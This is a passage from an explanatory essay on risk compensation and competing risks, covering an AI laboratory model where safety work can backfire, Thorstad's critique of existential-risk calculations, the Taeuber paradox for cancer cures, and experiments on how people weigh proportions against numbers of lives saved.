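The slope of this expression is e^(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S), which is zero when C = S − k. (If S is less than k, the laboratory builds nothing.) Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives:

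P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is 0, the laboratory considers a world without AI to be as bad as a catastrophe. The probability of survival is then e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work other people do. The laboratory responds to every safety improvement by building something dangerous enough to cancel it, so the offset is 100%.

If k is positive, as it presumably is for most people, more safety work makes survival less likely. The table uses k = 1.

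| Safety work, S | Capability the laboratory chooses | Survival | Survival if capability stays at 1 | Survival if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 95% | 86% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would by itself cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. But the laboratory responds by tripling its capability, and the risk rises to 53%. That response adds 31 percentage points of risk, which offsets about 180% of the 17-point direct benefit.

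The laboratory is acting rationally by its own values, because the extra capability is worth the extra risk and its expected result improves from 1.2 to 1.9. The post compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. The difference is that a catastrophe would also kill people who never use the laboratory's system, and they might not accept the same trade-off.

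The last column shows why the result may not hold in practice. If the laboratory can gain only so much from greater capability, safety work first lowers the probability of survival and then raises it. Aviation seems to have followed this path. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly, and further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

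According to the post, an offset above 100% is therefore likely only where the decision-maker both prefers a world without the technology to a catastrophe and is holding development far below the level it would otherwise reach for fear of accidents. Most offsets will probably be partial, partly because developers take time to respond. To limit the offset, the post recommends work that makes systems already due for release safer without making far riskier systems equally attractive.

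One commenter doubted that AI laboratories were holding back much. A laboratory already going as fast as it can cannot respond to better safety by speeding up, so safety work helps as it normally would. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this could change once companies could build systems with enormous benefits and large risks.

Another commenter objected that the model misidentifies what people disagree about. The commenter argued that people who build AI and people who work on its safety want much the same thing and would accept similar trade-offs between capability and risk, but disagree about how large the risk is. The author doubted that their aims were so alike, since someone who cares mostly about the next few decades seems more likely to build AI than someone who cares about the distant future. But the author accepted that differences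 in belief could matter more.

The model can represent a mistaken belief. Suppose the laboratory thinks that safety work is twice as effective as it is. It then chooses C = 2S − k, and the true probability of survival is:

P = e^(−(2 − k/S))

With k = 1 and S = 4, survival falls from 47% to 17%. Doubling the safety work without correcting the belief lowers survival further, to 15%. Correcting the belief restores it to 47% with no extra safety work. As the author replied, this kind of mistake doesn't change whether safety work helps or backfires. But if the objection is right, outsiders may help most by showing the laboratory how dangerous its system is, for example by testing it.

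### The climbing argument

In the laboratory model, safety work backfires because someone chooses to take more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that it can backfire simply because AI keeps getting more powerful. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so the fall could kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

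Their argument about AI has four premises:

- **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur. (They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
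- **Common Decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle for people who reject its conclusion and so must decide which premise to give up. They don't apply it to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

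*Optimists* reject Certain Failure because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They also argue that near-perfect safety takes ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. AI could help with safety too, but even if it were equally able to protect and to harm, harm would sometimes prevail by chance.

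These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but a defence can be imperfect without being certain to fail within any particular period. So a measure that makes failure less likely can be worthwhile even if it makes each failure worse. If it lowers the probability of failure from 100% to 40% and doubles the damage a failure does, expected harm still falls by 20%.

*Mitigators* reject Getting Worse. They would put a net under the climber, or limit the damage an AI system can do when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that nobody can undo a death. They add that mitigation might make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows ever faster over time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage,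 while an even chance of failure in year 3 or year 7 gives an average of 29. But they concede that some measures both prevent and soften falls. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher and give her something to grab as she fell, so a higher fall might do less damage.

*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Some argue that a serious failure would teach us more than a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they do so for every climb. Other holists argue that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since a powerful AI might create a terrible virus as easily as cure cancer.

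Total harm depends on how many failures happen as well as how bad each one is. Suppose that without safety measures there would be ten failures over some period, each killing 10,000 people, and that with them there would be two, each killing 30,000. Each failure would kill three times as many people, but total deaths would fall from 100,000 to 60,000.

In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be on the town and will kill 15 times as many people, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village.

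They classify this as an objection to Comparison, but Comparison is true in the example, because saving the village does make the first attack worse. The false premise is Getting Worse, since fewer people die overall even though the first attack is worse. The argument depends on this premise, because no other premise connects the size of the first failure to total harm. It is plausible for a climber whose first fall ends the climb, but much less plausible for a technology that people may go on developing after a failure.

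Cappelen and colleagues have a better reply, which is that the destruction of the village might put the town on its guard. Let q be the amount by which losing the village lowers the probability of the two later attacks. Saving the village saves 2,000 people but costs q × 430,000 lives on average, so the offset reaches 100% when:

q = 2,000 ÷ 430,000 ≈ 0.5%

Preventing an early disaster could therefore increase expected deaths if that disaster would have made a vastly larger one even slightly less likely. But q has to be a net effect. The measure that protects the village might also help protect the town, and investigators can often learn from a failed attack as well as from a successful one. Either would lower q, perhaps below zero.

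Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so bring a catastrophe sooner. This resembles the risk compensation in the laboratory model, and its size is just as uncertain. When *Notes on risk compensation* appeared, its author knew of no attempt to estimate the effect for AI or any other existential risk.

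## How does the answer change when the harm can happen only once?

A resident of the invented town who gets burned in March can still break a leg in June, so the town can add up its injuries. But a resident can die only once. If a fire kills them in March, a car crash that would have killed them in June no longer can. If a smoke alarm prevents the fire death, they die in the crash instead. Epidemiologists call such dangers *competing risks*, because the first to occur rules out the rest. Threats of human extinction are also competing risks.

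The alarms prevented the same number of injuries no matter how many other injuries the town had. But when a harm can happen only once, its possible causes are competing risks, and a defence against one of them prevents less harm as the others grow.

### Two risks of 90% and 10%

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction this century, one of 90% and one of 10%. Its chance of escaping both is 10% × 90%, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total to 90%, a fall of 1 percentage point. Removing the larger risk lowers it to 10%, a fall of 81 points. Removing the larger risk therefore reduces the total risk by 81 times as much, although the larger risk is only nine times as likely as the smaller.

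The two falls add up to 82 points, although removing both risks would lower the total by 91. The other 9 points are the cases in which both disasters would have struck, where removing only one of them saves nobody. In general, if a is the risk we remove and b is the combined probability of the other independent risks:

fall in total risk = a × (1 − b)

The table applies this to a defence that completely removes a 10% risk.

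| Other risks combined | Total before | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99% | 0.1 points |

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses how risks combine in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He notes that the effect nearly disappears when every risk is small. *A Critique of The Precipice* praises the mathematics in this chapter but faults other parts of it.

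Ord's estimates of existential risk are small enough that removing one risk would lower the total by nearly that risk's full size. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts the risk this century at about 10% from AI and 1 in 30, or 3.3%, from engineered pandemics. If these were the only risks and were independent, the total would be 13%. Removing the pandemic risk would lower the total by 3 percentage points instead of 3.3, and removing the AI risk would lower it by 9.7 instead of 10.

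Ord suggests that if we don't know which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. The critique objects that Ord doesn't justify this rule and that Owen Cotton-Barratt only conjectures it in the article that appears to be its source. "Contribution" is also ambiguous when risks are large. In the example with risks of 90% and 10%, the rule would divide the money 9 to 1 if contribution means probability, but 81 to 1 if it means how much removing the risk would lower total risk.

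*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a case where a small absolute improvement is worth more than a large one. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it to only 3.2%. The 5-point gain helps more than the 40-point gain because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25 instead of 2.

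If $100 million would buy either improvement, and part of the money would buy a proportionate part of that improvement, it is best to split the budget. Elga and colleagues prove that money should go first to the threat with the lowest ratio of current survival probability to the gain that the whole budget could buy. Here the best split is $60 million for the first threat and $40 million for the second, which raises the chances of surviving them to 7% and 56%, and the chance of surviving both to 3.9%.

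They then asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three threats. On average, people spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. The same pattern appeared in further tests that emphasised the chances of survival. This mistake would matter less with smaller risks. If the chances of surviving two threats were 90% and 99%, raising the 90% by one percentage point would be worth only 10% more than raising the 99% by the same amount.

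### The Taeuber paradox

Everyone dies of something, so curing a disease postpones deaths instead of preventing them for good. Cancer caused 18% of American deaths when the demographer Nathan Keyfitz studied the effect of a cure, which would have prevented about 350,000 deaths in its first year. But Keyfitz (1977) calculated in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated* that, at the death rates of 1964, a cure would have added only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to American men's life expectancy. He called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

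The 18% is the immediate effect of a cure, and the 3% is its lasting effect. Suppose a cure saves 30,000 people in one month. If their death rate from other causes is about 1% a year, only about 24 of them will die in the next month. As they age, more of them will die each year of heart disease and other illnesses. In a population of constant size, the death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so a 3% longer life lowers the death rate by only about 3% once the population has adjusted.

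The gain in life expectancy depends on how long people live after the cure saves them:

gain in life expectancy = fraction of people saved × average years each one gains

If a cure for cancer adds 2.265 years to life expectancy and 18% of people die of cancer, each person saved gains 12.6 years on average. This is only approximate because the two figures cover slightly different populations. If cancer killed the same proportion of people but mostly in childhood, and each person saved gained 60 years, a cure would add almost 11 years to life expectancy.

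Keyfitz also calculated how much a 1% cut in death rates at every age would lengthen the average life. The gain would be 1% if the risk of dying were the same at every age, and zero if everyone died at exactly 75. For American men, it was 0.33% at the death rates of 1930 and 0.21% at those of 1964. By 1964, medicine had eliminated many of the infections that killed the young, and the remaining causes of death were clustered in old age, when someone who escapes one cause soon dies of another.

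Yet progress against one disease can also make a cure for another more valuable. An analysis co-written by the demographer Canudas-Romo found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though falling cancer mortality had helped raise life expectancy over that period. This is probably because deaths from heart disease had also fallen, so people who died of cancer in 2000 would otherwise have had longer to live than those who died of it in 1970. In the formula for two risks, b had fallen, which increases the benefit of removing a.

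More recent estimates of the gain from a cure are somewhat larger than Keyfitz's but still modest. Using death rates from around 1989, the US government estimated the gain at 3.36 years for cancer and 6.73 for cardiovascular disease. ITIF's *Eliminating Cancer Deaths Generate $186 Trillion Total Economic Benefits Over 35-Year Period* (2026) reports an estimate by Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson that ending cancer deaths by 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths and save 380 million years of life over the next 35 years. That is about 12.4 years per death averted, close to the figure implied by Keyfitz's calculation half a century earlier.

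Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can also change which cause looks worst. In 2015, heart disease killed about 635,000 Americans and cancer about 597,000. But Americans lost 9.3 million years of life to cancer and 7.5 million to heart disease, because cancer tended to kill people younger. Accidents caused 5.4% of deaths and 10.6% of the years lost.

Keyfitz's calculations assume that causes of death are independent. If people who get cancer are more likely than others of their age to have heart disease, those saved from cancer will die sooner than the calculation predicts. Keyfitz therefore considered the 2.265 years an upper limit. The correction can be large. In one analysis, eliminating cardiovascular disease appeared by the usual method to add over a year more of life than eliminating cancer, but the two gains were about equal once researchers allowed for competing causes.

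### Risk per century and risk over many centuries

*Period risk* is the chance of a catastrophe in one unit of time, such as a century. *Cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole span. If the period risk is r in each of N periods, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^N, so:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

| Risk per century | Over 10 centuries | Over 100 centuries | Over 1,000 centuries |
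|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Halving the risk from 10% to 5% a century lowers the cumulative risk over 100 centuries by only 0.6 percentage points, but it raises the chance of survival more than 200-fold, from 0.003% to 0.6%.

Ord uses the formula in reverse to estimate the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below about 1 in 2,000 a century. This reasoning doesn't apply to engineered pandemics or AI, which have no such track record.

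### Bostrom's hundred million lives

In "Existential risk prevention as global priority" (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, which makes just over 10^16 future lives. He concludes that lowering existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point", or 1 in 100 million, is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8).

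The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this sounds like a tiny change only because Bostrom measures cumulative risk. A billion years is ten million centuries. At 10% a century, the chance of surviving them all is effectively zero. To raise it to 1 in 100 million, we would need a constant risk r such that:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

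r = 1 − 10^(−8/10,000,000) ≈ 0.00000184

The risk would have to fall to about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low. Starting from 10%, this is a relative cut of 99.998%, or about 54,000-fold, sustained for a billion years. Thorstad describes it as more than 100,000-fold, but that would require a starting risk above about 18%.

Thorstad is right that a tiny absolute cut in cumulative risk can require an enormous relative cut in period risk. But the calculation overstates the cut needed to gain a hundred million lives, because it counts only futures that last the full billion years. Bostrom's scenario has about a billion lives per century. If the risk stays at 10% per century, people who survive this century can expect an average of ten centuries of human life, including this one, or ten billion lives. Cutting this century's risk from 10%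 to 9% would therefore gain 1% of those lives, or a hundred million, even if later risks stayed the same.

That one-point cut is far easier than a 54,000-fold cut lasting a billion years, but it is still a million times as large as Bostrom's millionth of a point. Bostrom's figure would be right for this century if surviving the present danger guaranteed the whole billion years. As with a cure for cancer, the benefit depends on how soon something else would kill those who were saved.

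Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that originated with Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Surviving the current century is then worth v/r on average, including the current century. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r in absolute terms, so its value is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk cancels out. The table shows the value of halving this century's risk from three starting points.

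| Risk per century | Absolute reduction | Centuries expected if we survive this one | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5 | half a century |
| 2% | 1 point | 50 | half a century |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 500 | half a century |

In Thorstad's model of existential risk, cutting the risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, but cutting it by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2% to 1% gains half a century. People who think existential risk is high often see that as a reason to spend more on reducing it, which the model does not support.

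Assuming that we can lower the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. Starting from 20%, a permanent 10% relative cut is worth about 0.56 centuries, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Cutting only this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than ours, because more people live in them or live better. But even if value grows with the square of time, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

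### What if the danger is temporary?

All of these results assume that the risk stays constant for as long as humanity lasts. Many people who worry about extinction expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid it. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six and expects the dangerous period to last at most a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16%.

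A commenter on Thorstad's post put this into numbers. Suppose the risk is 10% a century for ten centuries and then drops to one in a million. The expected future is about 350 trillion lives. Now suppose we cut this century's risk by 1 part in 100 million, from 10% to 9.9999999%. The commenter valued this at 1.4 million lives, but the model gives about 390,000:

- The cut lowers the risk this century by 1 in a billion.
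- The chance of surviving the other nine dangerous centuries is 0.9^9, or 39%.
- After that, humanity can expect about a million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10^15 lives.

Multiplying the three gives about 390,000 lives. If the risk stayed at 10% forever, the same cut would be worth only 10 lives. The commenter gave the optimistic scenario a 5% chance, which reduces the 390,000 to about 19,000, still almost 2,000 times the value under constant risk.

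Thorstad agrees that reducing a temporary danger could be enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table assumes a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period and shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by 10%. The first three rows come from *High risk, low reward*, and the last row uses the same formula with the commenter's figure for later risk.

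| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 16,000 | 8,192 | 2,684 | 288 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for this weekend only and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

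Thorstad also doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity between countries, for example, would lead governments to consider the whole world's safety instead of their own citizens'. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so for them this would raise the importance of preventing extinction by at most 20 times, while lowering the risk from 20% to 0.1% would take a 200-fold cut.

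Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational society would spend more and more on safety. Under certain conditions, this spending drives existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while most people who think the risk is high believe it comes from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. And countries may spend too little, because each would prefer others to pay for safety that benefits everyone.

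*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies partly on that possibility, arguing that we should give at least some credence to a future in which AI almost eliminates the risk of extinction. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls only 100-fold. That reduction makes little difference if the future could contain 10^52 people, one of the estimates the post uses.

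One reader replied that this argument is different from the usual one and assumes more. It depends on a technology that is both extremely dangerous and able to remove nearly all other dangers, so people who doubt that such AI is possible have no reason to accept the argument. Another reader noted that expected payoffs in ordinary life often decline as promised rewards get larger, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be an exception.

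Still, uncertainty about future risk does favour Thorstad's critics. Suppose we think there is a 95% chance that the risk is 10% in every century and a 5% chance that it is one in a million. Humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is then about 5%, because it would almost certainly survive if the lower risk is the true one. If we instead averaged the two risks and applied the resulting 9.5% to every century, the chance would be effectively zero.

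The two sides agree on the formula but disagree about the numbers to put into it. In the commenter's example, the optimistic scenario adds more than the 10 lives gained under constant risk unless its probability is below about 1 in 39,000. Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to expect the scenario, but justifying odds that low would take much stronger evidence. How far the risk falls matters just as much. If it fell only to 0.1% a century, a 5% chance of the scenario would add about 19 lives instead of 19,000. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time, but using it still requires an estimate of how far and how soon the risk will fall.

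## Why do people mistake shares for amounts?

Most people can tell at once that 90% is a lot, because they know the scale stops at 100%. They find it harder to judge 4,500 lives without another number to compare it with. A percentage can therefore influence a decision more than an amount, even among people who want to save as many lives as possible. Psychologists call this *proportion dominance*. Its strength depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, and one well-known experiment on it has failed to replicate.

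### The same lives in a larger group

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, asked visitors to Pittsburgh's airport how much priority they would give to barriers and a footbridge at a road junction where two pedestrians died each year. Some read that these were 2 of the 4 people who died in accidents at the junction the year before. Others read that they were 2 of 112 road deaths in southwestern Pennsylvania, or 2 of 1,700 in the whole state.

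The project would prevent the same two deaths in every version. But on a ten-point scale, people rated its priority about 0.5 points higher when the comparison was with 4 deaths than when it was with 112, and 0.9 points higher than when it was with 1,700. With only 35 to 40 people per version, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found a similar effect on willingness to pay for government medical insurance. People would pay less to cover a disease when more of its patients were incurable, even though the number who could be cured stayed the same. In a second experiment, people would pay the same for a reduction in risk whether the description gave a percentage or a number of lives, although they knew some of the risks were more common than others. Baron suggests people tend to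 confuse proportions with differences.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 54 students compared aid programmes for Rwandan refugees with programmes to improve roads or create jobs. One aid programme would save 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000, and the other would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. The students favoured aid more when it went to the smaller camp. When asked at the end to compare the two camps directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger one and 42% had no preference.

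In the second experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. This would meet another 45% of the need in a small camp and another 2% in a large one. The students rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly thought that the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

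### What changes when people compare the options?

In a third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues gave 165 students two tasks about the same three diseases. The students first saw how many people each disease killed, one disease per page, and wrote the smallest number of lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives for the deadlier diseases. The table's third column shows this group's median answers.

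The students then saw how many lives each treatment would actually save, with all three on the same page, and ranked them for funding.

| Disease | Deaths a year | Lives required for $10 million | Lives saved in the ranking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 9,000 (60%) | 10,000 (67%) |
| B | 160,000 | 60,000 (38%) | 15,000 (9%) |
| C | 290,000 | 100,000 (34%) | 20,000 (7%) |

The answers to the first task imply that these students would pay about $1,100 to save a life from disease A but only $100 to save one from disease C. In the second task, about 60% of all the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion. (The rest were inconsistent. The manuscript gives their share as 34%, which would bring the total to 110%, so at least one figure is wrong.)

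One reason for the change is that a number is easier to judge next to another number. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an experiment with two second-hand dictionaries, one with 5,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the first, because they couldn't tell whether 5,000 entries was a lot, while people who saw both offered more for the second. Similarly, people would donate no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100 when they saw only one project, but almost twice as much when they saw both.

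A proportion is easier to judge on its own than an amount, because it already compares a part with a whole. In ten experiments with 9,187 people, Erlandsson tested seven features of aid projects, including the age of the people in need and whether donors knew those people's identities. The proportion rescued was the easiest feature to judge when people saw only one project.

But the fall from 65% to 16% in the disease experiment doesn't measure the effect of comparison alone, because the two tasks also gave students different information. In the first, students had only the number of deaths to judge by, while in the second they knew how many lives each treatment would save.

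In another experiment by Jenni and Loewenstein, comparing the options directly made no difference. They asked 127 people about two road safety programmes. One would save all 25 people who died each year at a particular interchange, and the other would save 25 of the 50,000 who died on roads nationwide. Of those who rated the programmes separately, 51% rated the first higher. Of those who compared them directly, 51% considered the first more important and only 7% chose the second.

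Both programmes here saved the same number of lives, so choosing the higher proportion didn't mean saving fewer. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, tested with 100 students how much having to save fewer would change the choice. When choosing between saving 10 of 10 people and 10 of 100, students picked the higher proportion 62% of the time. When the second option saved 11 of 100, this fell to 35%, but those students were still giving up a life for the higher proportion.

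Choosing the higher proportion also meant saving only slightly fewer lives in the experiments by Bartels, whose figures for Milwaukee's water treatment appeared earlier. In one scenario, a limited supply of antibiotics could save 225 of 300 people exposed to anthrax in one city or 230 of 920 in another. Choosing the first city saves five fewer people, or about 2% fewer, but triples the proportion saved. Across this and similar scenarios, some about wildlife or other natural resources, 44 students favoured the higher proportion in 48% of their responses, even though they could see both options. Fewer students chose the highest proportion in the disease ranking, perhaps because doing so meant saving half as many people.

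Most people seem to regard their preference for proportions as a mistake once they think about it. Bartels asked 70 other students, after they had made their choices, how much weight each consideration deserved, and 49 rated the difference in numbers as more important than the difference in proportions. Students who had favoured a higher proportion also tended to say they should have given it less weight, or given the numbers more.

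Yet people make the same mistake with their own money. Bartels asked students what discount on a $20 calculator would be as attractive as $10 off a $100 jacket. The answer should be $10, but many students said $2, which is the same percentage off. He asked other students what discount on the jacket would match $10 off the calculator, and many said $50. Across both versions, about a third of answers matched the percentage.

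### What survived replication?

In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the two refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. In all three runs of the first experiment, people preferred to save lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. In both runs of the second, people preferred the smaller camps, as in the original.

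The table shows how strongly camp size affected people's ratings, measured by partial eta squared. This is the fraction of the variation in ratings that camp size accounts for, excluding variation due to other factors in the experiment.

| Experiment | Original | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| First: aid compared with roads or jobs | 0.14, favouring the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, favouring the large camp |
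| Second: the water plane | 0.55, favouring small camps | 0.62 and 0.24, favouring small camps |

The replications leave little reason to trust the first result, which came from only 54 students. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had explained that result by proposing that people become less sensitive to lives as the number at risk grows, much as a candle adds less noticeable light to a bright room than to a dark one. They called this *psychophysical numbing* and considered it part of how the mind works. If it were that general, three large replications should not have found the reverse.

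The second result is much firmer, which may be because the water-plane scenarios stated the percentages. Students read that aid would raise the share of the need met from 5% to 50%, or from 5% to 7%. The first experiment gave only the size of each camp, and people might have taken a larger camp as a sign of greater need. Ziano and colleagues consider several other possible causes, including how people compared the programmes, their political views and their knowledge of the subject. They didn't repeat the disease experiment, so the evidence that comparison weakens the effect still depends partly on the original 165 students.

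The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people often give weight to a proportion when they are shown one, especially if they see one option at a time or if choosing the higher proportion leads to few or no extra deaths.

### Confusion, groups and quick answers

Baron's explanation, that people confuse a proportion with an amount, works best when they see only one option. It works less well for the anthrax scenario, where people can see that 230 is more than 225. *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference* (Bartels and Burnett, 2011) makes this objection and suggests that proportions matter more to people who picture those at risk as a group. If we picture all the otters as one group rather than as separate animals, for example, we may care more about what share of the group survives than about the 50 otters saved.

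They tested this on 30 students with animations of the people or animals at risk. The figures moved onto the screen separately in one version and together, like soldiers marching, in the other. The final pictures and numbers were identical. On a scale from 0 (strongly favouring the larger number saved) to 1 (strongly favouring the larger proportion), the average was 0.34 when the figures moved separately and 0.56 when they moved together. The sample was small, but neither numbing nor confusion would obviously predict this difference.

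Mata found signs that some people answer too quickly. Students who gave up a life to save a higher proportion tended to decide faster. They also did worse in a game where they chose one of two trays and won if they drew a red ball from it. For example, one tray might have 1 red ball in 10 and the other 9 in 100. The first gives a better chance (10% against 9%), but people often choose the second because it has more red balls. This is the opposite mistake, since it ignores the proportion when only the proportion matters. A general liking for proportions should have helped those students in the game, so they seem instead to have picked whichever number stood out.

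People may also neglect amounts when there is no proportion to distract them. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a survey about car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more to lower their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. The larger reduction is worth three times as much if each unit of risk matters equally.

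### How doctors and patients read the figures

A drug's relative risk reduction is almost always larger than its absolute risk reduction, because the baseline risk is below 100%. Bobbio and colleagues (1994) showed doctors the results of one drug trial in several forms, as though they came from different trials. The drug had cut heart problems by 34% in relative terms and by 1.4 percentage points in absolute terms. The risk had therefore fallen from about 4.1% to 2.7%, and 71 people would have to take the drug to prevent one case. Doctors were much more willing to prescribe the drug when they saw the 34% figure.

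This doesn't prove that the doctors misunderstood the relative reduction. Nobody can work out the absolute reduction from the 34% without the baseline risk, and a doctor might reasonably have assumed a higher baseline. Malenka and colleagues (1993) tested patients' understanding more directly. Patients generally preferred a drug described by its relative benefit to an equally effective one described by its absolute benefit. When told the baseline risk, only 28% could work out how many deaths the drug would prevent, which only requires multiplying the baseline risk by the relative reduction.

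In a systematic review, Akl and colleagues (2011) found that people understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well but were considerably more willing to adopt a treatment when shown the relative reduction. The number needed to treat was neither clearer nor more persuasive than the absolute reduction.

Showing the risk both with and without treatment may help a little. In an online survey, 762 doctors, other health workers and students judged whether treatments for chronic pain had a small, medium or large effect. When they saw both risks, 56% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This was the best result among the eight formats tested. When they saw the risk ratio, which is used to calculate the relative reduction, they did worse and tended to mistake small effects for larger ones, although they felt relatively confident about using it.

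### When a harm becomes rare, its definition can widen

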